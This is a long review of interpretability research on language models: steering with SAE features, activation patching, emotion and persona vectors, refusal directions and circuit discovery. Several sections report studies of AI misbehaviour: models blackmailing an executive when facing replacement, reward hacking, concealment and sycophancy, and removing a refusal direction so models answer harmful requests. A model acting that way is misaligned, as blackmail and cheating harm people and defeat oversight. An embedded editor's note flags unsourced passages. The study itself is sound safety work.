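Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, adding numbers, and working out which of two people received something. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test the predictions.

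For the features with the steepest regression slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of a small steering step, depending on the model. The attribution score matched the steering effect almost exactly. The close match is expected, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent, and a gradient is bound to be accurate for changes that small.

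Larger steps are closer to how people use steering. When the researchers pushed a feature from FDFI's selection by its highest observed activation, the attribution score was off by more than half in 4 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65 and 74 per cent.

Ablating single features tests the predictions with edits of a realistic size. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the regression in only 17 to 35 per cent. The regression did worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time, because it used only a feature's activity at the last token of the prompt. If the feature was inactive there, the regression predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer.

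A comparison on a fixed steering edit avoids this problem. The slope and the attribution score were both clearly different from zero in 141 cases, and they had opposite signs in 27 of those, or about a fifth. Inferring the direction of an effect from correlation is therefore wrong often enough to matter, but much less often than the ablation figures suggest. Correlation is less reliable for estimating the size of an effect, since the regression typically predicted an ablation effect 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution score, even when the researchers averaged each feature's activity over the whole prompt.

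The choice of method also affects which features researchers select. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest steering effect, across 28 combinations of model and task. With a small steering push, the attribution score succeeded in all 28 and FDFI in 4, while random choice would succeed in about 3. With a push equal to the highest observed activation, the attribution score succeeded in 16, and with a push five times larger, it succeeded in 5.

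They then used each method to select sets of up to ten features and ablated those sets on new prompts. The sets selected by attribution had larger effects than those selected by correlation in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those selected by FDFI in 23. However, the average advantage over FDFI was uncertain enough that there may be no real difference.

Gradients are therefore a low-compute way to find features worth testing, but those features still have to be tested. A high attribution score also doesn't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour, or whether it is the only route to it.

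### Features that detect and features that affect output

These mismatches arise partly because some features mostly reflect the input, while others mostly influence the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They began with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's final output matrix to show which tokens the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

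A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. To compute the output score, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They measured how much more likely the model became to produce one of those 20 tokens.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Moderate steering with it did not make the model mention the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, and the feature's top logit-lens tokens were all forms of "hair".

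Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In random samples from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Features for abstract concepts may well be among these, and the scores could also miss such features in other layers. For example, a feature that made a model more cautious without favouring particular words would have a low output score even if it strongly affected behaviour.

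Arad and colleagues found that removing features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of relevant words in steered text, while removing random features made no real difference. The result is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A better test is whether this filter helps on a benchmark that other researchers designed.

### Steering compared with simple baselines

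Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, created such a benchmark for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers per model from the published labels of SAE features. After steering a model towards a concept, they had a language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0.

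Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with several alternatives. Prompting asks the model to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then steers along the resulting direction. ReFT-r1, which they introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept. The table shows scores for Gemma-2-9B, including later SAE results from Arad and colleagues.

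| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts, and simple methods such as difference in means did best. The test included hard cases in which a text contained a related word in a different sense. The simple methods had labelled examples of each concept, which SAEs do not use in training. But 144 examples were enough, and a language model could write them all for less than a cent.

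With the filter, SAEs overtook ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came close to it at layer 20. The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered SAEs already beat the original results. The comparison also seems to favour the filtered SAEs. Each concept in the benchmark comes from the label of an SAE feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the SAEs' score, while the other methods are scored on the full set of concepts.

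*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought SAEs close to LoRA's performance by using labelled data to select and name the features. This suggests that poor labels caused part of the original failure, since a useful feature performs badly when its label leads a researcher to use it for the wrong concept. But using labelled data gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, their ability to find concepts without labelled examples.

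*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest correlation-type scores does not give the best steering. Other features steer about as well if their directions are similar to that of a probe for the behaviour, so adding them may help when an SAE has split one concept into several features.

These results help in choosing how to control a model, but they only indirectly test whether SAEs find the model's own mechanisms. Prompting works best, yet a successful prompt does not show which internal parts produced the response. A trained direction can also steer well by pushing the activations into a state the model never reaches on its own.

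### The same word in different dictionaries

Ablation avoids part of this problem because it removes something that was already active. But its result can depend on which SAE a researcher uses. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this using the simplest features they could find, those active on a single word and its variants, such as "Egypt" and "Egyptian". Researchers can compare two SAEs' features for the same word without deciding whether two abstract concepts match.

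They surveyed 3.9 million features in six models, using three families of SAE: GemmaScope (grouped with an older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope and a community set called BatchTopK. They then ablated single-word features and measured the change in the logit of each feature's word. For comparison, they ablated random features of similar strength from the same SAE. Ablating the single-word features did significantly more damage in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, after correction for the number of tests.

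Many of the effects were small. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, ablating the median feature lowered its word's logit by only about 0.002. Ablations in late layers had larger direct effects on the output, while those in early layers disrupted subsequent layers more.

The SAE families differed in how much the model seemed to depend on each feature. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens to rank the tokens the model favoured immediately after an ablation. For 96 to 98 per cent of LlamaScope features, the word's rank number at most doubled, which they interpret as a sign that other features make up for the loss. For GemmaScope features in the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent.

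This difference could be due to the models, however, because the LlamaScope SAEs came from Llama-based models and the GemmaScope ones from Gemma models. In another Gemma model, 91 per cent of GemmaScope features met the same test. The measure also matters, because features that look replaceable when judged by rank can still have a sizeable effect on the logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the median LlamaScope feature lowered its word's logit by 0.37.

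Comparisons within one model are more informative. Cho and colleagues found 627 pairs of features for the same word at the same layer, one from GemmaScope and one from BatchTopK. Ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered the word's rank by about 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature. In one layer, ablating the GemmaScope feature for "al" lowered its logit by 0.38, compared with 2.72 for the BatchTopK feature. The two features' automatic labels were "the word et" and "et al. citation abbreviation", so even features for the same short word may not be exact counterparts.

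On the Gemma-2-2B pairs, results from the two families usually agreed on how many later layers depended on a feature for a code or mathematics term (93 per cent of pairs), but seldom did for common function words (29 per cent), possibly because several features can jointly represent a very frequent word and each SAE divides it among them differently. Individual features also had larger effects in SAEs that allowed fewer active features. In one layer, ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average when a TopK SAE kept 25 features active, but by 0.036 when it kept 100.

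A finding that "the feature for this word is necessary" therefore depends partly on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues expect features for complex concepts to be at least as unstable, because it is harder to establish that two of them match, but they did not test this.

### Effects that change with the context

Even within one SAE, a feature can affect the output without pushing it in a consistent direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were active in nearly all successful examples of tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. In one task, the prompt paired arbitrary trigger words with arbitrary labels, and Gemma-2-2B had to give the right label. Ablating nine of these features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent on examples it had answered correctly. Ablating random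 sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

The researchers then ablated each feature separately on different prompts and compared the changes in the logits. Of 239 features selected for such tasks, across three SAE designs, only three changed the logits in one consistent direction. Most of the others had no pattern clear enough for the method to classify, and nearly all the rest changed the logits in many different directions.

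A feature that helps with copying has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits must vary even if its function stays the same. But the effects of features linked to which country a city is in were not much more consistent. Of 10,632 such features with enough data, 25 had effects in one direction and about 2,000 had effects confined to a few directions.

A refusal feature could similarly have a stable role in refusing while making an apology more likely in one conversation and a question more likely in another. Researchers could miss that role if they looked only for a fixed change in the output, or mistake one of the feature's effects for its whole function if they tested it on a narrow set of prompts.

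### When patching a direction misleads

Activation patching seems to offer stronger evidence, because it uses values that the model actually computed. But when researchers patch only one direction, the result can still be an activation that the model never produces. The standard method replaces the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v, where v has length 1, with the corresponding part of an activation g from another input:

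h′ = h + (v · g − v · h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes how this can produce an "interpretability illusion". Suppose an activation has two entries, u and w. u is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Later layers add 10w to the output, but w is 0 on every real input. The model's output is therefore the same whether or not the concept is present.

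Now suppose a researcher patches along (u + w)/√2, the direction halfway between the two entries. An input with the concept has activation (1, 0), and one without it has (−1, 0). Their components along this direction differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and produces (0, 1). This sets w to 1 and raises the output by 10. The researcher seems to have found the direction that carries the concept to the output, but the model never used w.

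Patching along u alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use u. Patching along w alone doesn't change it either, because w is 0 on both inputs. Patching along a direction at an angle θ from u changes the output by 10 sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees, so an automatic search for the direction with the largest effect would choose this misleading mixture of u and w. Replacing the whole activation would reveal the mistake in this example, since it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

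Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov et al. accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated, though they credit the original examples with advancing the field.

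A small change to the example shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Suppose w is 0.1 when the concept is present and −0.1 when it is absent. The model now uses w, and its output changes from −1 to 1 when the concept appears. Patching along the same halfway direction turns (−1, −0.1) into (0.1, 1), which moves the output from −1 to 10. The direction contains part of the pathway the model actually uses, but the patch exaggerates its effect more than fivefold. Researchers can detect this exaggeration by comparing the effect of the patch, here 11, with the difference between the model's ordinary outputs on the two inputs, here 2.

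## Experiments on emotions, refusal and personas

Researchers usually study an abstract concept in a language model by finding a direction for it in the model's activations and then steering the model along that direction. Emotions are a useful starting point because several groups have repeated the same experiments on different models.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which describes directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) rebuilt the method from the published description, applied it to the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the two sets of results.

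The method starts with short stories. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all, and had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e is the average over its own stories minus the average over all the stories:

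vₑ = E[h | e] − E[h]

Such a vector can also reflect grammar, topic or style. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions along which those activations varied. They then removed the top directions, which together accounted for half of that variation, from every emotion vector.

They then checked the vectors on new prompts. Some prompts implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message about a dog that had died. Others changed only a number. In "I just took X mg of Tylenol for my back pain", the reading for "afraid" rose with the dose. Hong found similar results in Llama. The intended emotion had the highest reading in 9 of 12 scenarios, where guessing would get about one right, and the readings moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 tests with changing numbers.

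The tests with numbers are more informative than those with stories, because a story's vocabulary alone can reveal its emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to recognise emotions using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order and context. Yet on stories from an independent replication, the averages identified the right emotion out of 12 between 41 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife contains many words associated with desperation, even if it never uses the word "desperate". Averaging word vectors can't do the same when only a Tylenol dose changes, because the words stay almost the same.

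Subtracting an average can also make emotions look more distinct than they are. With only two emotions, the formula would make their vectors exact opposites, however similar the emotions were. This effect is much weaker with 171 emotions, but the subtraction still removes whatever they all share. *World Properties without World Models* recounts a similar problem in a study of "pain" directions in 25 open models. The pain direction at first had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, which suggested that it was specific to pain. But the researchers had subtracted a comparison set that included frightening and unhappy sentences. When they used a neutral comparison set instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

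### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what Claude does by giving it pairs of activities and asking which it would prefer. There were 64 activities, ranging from helpful tasks to unsafe ones. The researchers converted Claude's choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

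The researchers then steered Claude with an emotion vector while it read some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's original association with preference and its effect when added was 0.85.

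This is good evidence that the vectors can change Claude's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that Claude normally forms preferences this way. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and edits of that size can push a model into states it wouldn't otherwise reach.

Hong's results for Llama matched the correlations but not the steering:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
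|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference, pleasant emotion | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation with preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Change in rating after adding the pleasant emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Change in rating after adding "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between association and steering effect | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved Llama's ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to the unsafe and unpleasant activities, whose ratings fell so much under positive steering that they outweighed the gains of the helpful ones. He notes that an earlier run with fewer kinds of activity gave the expected sign for all ten emotions it tested. If he is right, the sign of the average depends on which activities the researcher includes. But Claude's test covered the same eight categories, so the choice of categories can't fully explain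 why the two models' results differ. Hong also steered at a single layer, while the original description mentions "middle layers", which could mean several.

The correlation of −0.96 is weaker evidence of robust causal structure than Hong suggests. A change of 4.6 Elo points shifts the odds of an even choice only to about 50.7 per cent, and the 35 vectors are far from independent, since many differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. The replication does show that a vector can predict a model's preferences about as well as Claude's did and still fail to change them in the same way.

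### Reward hacking and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude during tests of misbehaviour, including one for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing what the task asks. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out an odd difference between two of the results. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, but its writing stayed composed. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made it cheat more often, but its writing became agitated, with capitalised outbursts and an open statement that it meant to cheat.

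Another test used a blackmail scenario that Anthropic had developed in 2025. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Steering Claude towards desperation made it more likely to threaten to reveal the affair.

*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. The unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of trials. The rate was 89 per cent with desperation added, 91 with calm subtracted and 82 with calm added. All three changes are in the expected direction, and *Gemotions* describes them as demonstrating causal influence. But with 100 trials each, even the gap between 82 and 91 per cent could fairly easily arise by chance (p is about 0.06), and none of the steered rates is clearly different from 86. The experiment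 also had no condition with a random vector of the same length, so it couldn't separate the effect of calm from the effect of disturbing the model.

The structure of the vectors held up much better in Gemma than their effects did. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the main axis of variation ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions at all 11 layers tested.

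Work on smaller models has produced similar results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering raised the reading for the target emotion in all nine models it tested, which had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. This is a modest result, since the reading comes from the models' activations and not their writing. At similar steering strengths, the increase for "happy" ranged from 16 in one model to 7,591 in another, mostly because the models' activations have different shapes, so the larger number doesn't mean a stronger emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but became garbled profanity when steered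 towards anger.

### Emotions or situations

Even where steering works, the vector may not represent an emotion. Stories about desperate people also describe people running out of options, so a vector built from them could represent the emotion, the situation or both.

Peiris argues that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching, and that these happen to overlap with the words people use for emotions. The argument rests mainly on results in Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for positive emotions made Mythos Preview take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions made it stop and think. In another, the "desperate" reading rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once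 it found a way to cheat. Negative emotion therefore seems to protect against one kind of misbehaviour and to precede another.

Steering can't settle which direction makes a model cheat, because adding one direction can also add part of another. Suppose the directions for "desperate" and "few options left" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding 5 units of "desperate" then also adds 3 units of "few options left". The model will cheat more often whether later layers use the first direction or only the second.

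Some of Peiris's arguments are less convincing. She holds that if desperation really caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but a representation can affect a choice without affecting the tone of the text. She also objects that different emotions lead to different misbehaviour, but this is no great problem for the emotional account, since the same is true of people. Her better point is that both accounts predict most of the published results. She proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which the model hid what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed using SAE features such as concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the concealment features were strongly active while the emotion readings stayed flat, something important to the behaviour would lie outside the emotion vectors. This would be a useful test of whether emotion readings can serve as an alarm.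 To find out which representation the model uses, researchers would still have to change one while holding the other fixed.

*The Geometry of Yes* tries this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Positive emotions raise sycophancy in Claude, and the post asks whether this happens because they overlap with a wish for approval. It built one direction, p, from "happy", "loving" and "proud", and another, c, from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. With p scaled to length 1, the part of c that doesn't overlap with p is

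c′ = c − (c · p) p

In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering along c, the approval-seeking direction, raised the rate of sycophantic answers from about 20 to 80 per cent. Steering along c′, which is c without the part it shares with positive emotion, left the rate at about 18 per cent. In the opposite test, steering with positive emotion still raised sycophancy after the researchers removed the part it shared with approval-seeking. Results were similar in Gemma 3 27B. The post describes c′ as lowering sycophancy, but the drop in Qwen was only about two percentage points. The finding that approval-seeking loses its effect without the shared part is more secure.

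That rules out one explanation, but the shared part need not be an emotion either. It could reflect a friendly style of writing that training has tied to agreement. According to the post, naturally sycophantic answers may not depend on these directions. The post also reports that less positive emotion made answers harsher to some extent in Qwen but not at all in Gemma, a side effect previously reported in Claude.

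### An attempt at emotion circuits

None of these experiments identifies the parts of the model that produce an emotion vector or respond to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, proposing circuits for six emotions in Llama 3.2 3B: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust.

They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotional words and told the model to respond to each in a given emotion. From its activations they calculated a direction for each emotion at each layer. They then ranked the neurons by how much each one added along that direction. If neuron j has activation gⱼ and writes the list of numbers wⱼ to the residual stream, its contribution to emotion e is

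cⱼ = gⱼ (wⱼ · vₑ)

They ablated attention heads one at a time and measured how far the activation moved back along the direction. Finally, they nudged each attention or MLP block to see how much it affected the emotion direction near the end of the model, and gave the more influential blocks a larger share of the circuit. Llama 3.2 3B has 56 such blocks, and the circuit for each emotion has 560 neurons and heads, an average of ten per block.

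When the researchers added the typical activity for an emotion to these parts, without instructing the model to be emotional, it expressed the right emotion in 99.65 per cent of new cases, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 91 per cent with ordinary steering and 99 per cent with a direct instruction. The improvement over steering was largest for surprise, which rose from 68 to 100 per cent.

The method worked much less well on Qwen2.5 7B. Even at double strength, it succeeded in only 66 per cent of cases overall and 18 per cent for anger, while a direct instruction succeeded in about 92 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. That could explain the low rate for anger, but the rate for disgust, which is also a negative emotion, was 100 per cent.

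The ablation results are also mixed. In Qwen, removing the two top-ranked neurons in each layer lowered the emotion score by between 71 and 200 points, depending on the emotion, while removing two random neurons lowered it by 0.3. Some of this large difference follows from the method, because the score measures how far the activations point along the emotion direction, and the researchers had picked the neurons that push furthest along it. For attention heads, removing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129 points, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. When the researchers removed larger numbers of heads, the top-ranked ones lowered the score more than random ones did, but the difference was often modest.

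More importantly, the researchers never tested the connections between these parts. A list of influential neurons and heads could contain several separate routes, or parts that respond to an emotion without passing it on. Path patching could distinguish these cases. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the model's emotional expression survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, so there is no faithfulness score. Adding activity to 560 chosen parts is best seen as a more precise form of steering, which was very effective in Llama.

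### Refusal

Refusal is easier to study than emotion, because a model either answers a request or declines it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models and found a direction in each model's activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models seldom refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Within those tests, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is more than most of the emotion studies established.

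The title's "single direction" suggests something stronger, that no other direction would do. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that others do. They found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here means every mixture

v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

in which none of the amounts a₁ to aₖ is negative. With two directions, the cone is a wedge, and any arrow inside the wedge affects refusal.

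A wedge could still reflect one mechanism that researchers had measured imprecisely, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that don't influence each other. Directions at right angles can still do so. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and the next layer replaces y with x + y. The two entries are at right angles, but removing x also changes y one layer later. The researchers therefore required that removing one direction leave the model's use of the other almost unchanged, including in later layers. They found several directions that met this condition and still affected refusal much more than random ones. The effect weakened with each further direction, either because the search became harder or because a model has only a few such directions.

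They conclude that several independent mechanisms underlie refusal. Interfering with any one of them weakens refusal, so the mechanisms look more like separate conditions that must all hold, such as detecting that a request is harmful and selecting a refusal, than like alternative routes. Removing one of several alternative routes, such as one of a pair of backup heads, would leave refusal intact. Finding the directions isn't enough to confirm this interpretation, because nobody has traced what each one responds to.

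A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the necessary information, or because it is being too cautious. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and related behaviour and found a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused.

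These findings are consistent with each other if the eleven directions share a component that controls whether the model refuses, but differ in components that affect the wording. A researcher who tested only one category would find a direction that controls refusal and could easily mistake all of it for the refusal mechanism. The directions look interchangeable when researchers only count refusals, but the wording of the refusals differs between them.

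### Personas

A persona is broader than an emotion or a refusal because it affects how a model behaves across many subjects. Interest in personas grew after Betley and colleagues (2025) reported what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. The researchers compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, then steered with each of those that had increased most. The feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

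This is stronger evidence than a feature chosen by its label would provide, because the researchers found this one through a change in the model that had caused the misbehaviour, and steering worked in both directions. The result suggests that fine-tuning on bad code mainly made the model draw on a type of character it had already learned from text, rather than building a new mechanism.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of a Qwen model and found that removing it also reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on different data, so the direction is unlikely to be an artifact of one dataset. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) built directions for traits such as sycophancy and making things up. The further fine-tuning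 moved a model along one of these directions, the more the model tended to show that trait.

According to Peiris, steering Mythos Preview with a "perfectionist" persona made it deliberate more and act less destructively, and so did steering it with "paranoia", an emotion. Both vectors may therefore be acting through something they share, such as general caution. Similarly, "toxic persona" could be a good description of the texts that activate OpenAI's feature but too narrow or too broad a description of the information later layers use from it. To find out, researchers would have to trace which parts of the model activate the feature when the model reads a harmless question, and which parts carry the feature's influence to the answer.

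### The Jacobian lens

To use emotion vectors or persona features, researchers must either decide in advance what to look for or label what they find. They can also translate an activation from the middle of the model into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this, and the company's 2026 paper on a "workspace" inside its models uses these translations to study the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers.

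The simpler logit lens ignores the layers still to run, so it often fails in early and middle layers, where the model may store a concept in a form that only later layers turn into words. A Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each entry of the final activation changes as each entry of an earlier one changes. The Jacobian lens includes it to allow for the remaining layers. For an activation h and the model's output matrix W, the two readings are:

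logit lens: W h

Jacobian lens: W J h

Suppose the first two entries of a middle activation are 2 and 0, later layers write three times the first entry into the second, and the output matrix gives the word "Texas" a score equal to the second entry. The logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens gives it 6 because the Jacobian contains the factor of 3.

If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, such a reading could reveal "Texas" before the model produces "Austin". The reading is more closely tied to the model's own workings than a probe is, because it depends on how later layers respond to the activation. But a Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, and like the attribution scores discussed earlier, it can be wrong about large ones. A concept can also appear in the reading without contributing to the answer, so researchers still have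 to replace "Texas" with, say, "California" and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

Even a successful replacement would leave most of the pathway unknown. The Jacobian adds together every route from the chosen layer to the output, so two models could have the same Jacobian even if one uses a single attention head and the other uses fifty. It also contains no information about the earlier layers, where the model linked Dallas to Texas.

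<!-- Note for the editor: S7 and S11 are not used here, because the researcher's note leaves open whether the "not to be used" bar covers them. What the section tells of the Sofroniew paper comes from the replications and commentaries (S1, S4, S8, S9, S10), so Claude's own blackmail and reward-hacking rates are missing. The passages on Arditi, Joad, Betley, OpenAI, Soligo, Chen and the Jacobian lens had no pages behind them and need checking against the originals. -->

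## Finding circuits by patching a model's own components

Researchers have traced circuits most completely for narrow tasks with one right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. This task is far simpler than fear or refusal, but later researchers tested many of their methods on it, and work on it exposed several of the problems that affect research on harder behaviours.

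### The indirect object circuit

To find a circuit, a researcher needs a measure of the behaviour and pairs of prompts that produce it to different degrees. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many sentences of this kind. They used these sentences as clean prompts. Their corrupted prompts kept the same structure but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so no name was clearly right.

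They worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they took each of the 144 attention heads in turn and replaced what it sends directly to the output with its value from the corrupted prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers mattered much. Three of them, which the researchers called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it, raising the score of the right name. Two others lower the score of the name they attend to.

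The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the connections into the name movers identified four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Patching the connections into those four identified heads that detect a repeated name. The circuit therefore finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

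Wang and colleagues also found that the heads that detect repetition mostly pass on the position where the repeated name, "John", first occurred, rather than the name itself. Changing the position they signalled lowered the score at least 88 per cent as much as patching the four later heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching those heads.

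The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head ablated, it kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. The circuit also led the researchers to predict correctly that, if the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to answer "John". When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John". They concede that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

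The account still has gaps. The researchers left the MLP blocks intact, although the model cannot do the task when they remove all the MLP blocks after the first layer. They also ran a demanding test of completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets with the worst mismatch, they found differences of up to 3.09 points, nearly as large as the original 3.56. A circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was the better description.

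### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long series of experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps. A researcher first chooses a behaviour and the prompts and metric used to test it, then decides what counts as a part, such as a head or a neuron. The third step is to patch parts and connections to find which ones can be removed with little effect on the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching. People still have to choose the task and work out what the remaining parts do.

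ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each connection between components is an edge. It starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the activation passing along that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If G is the full model and H is what remains of the circuit so far, ACDC permanently removes an edge e when

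D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

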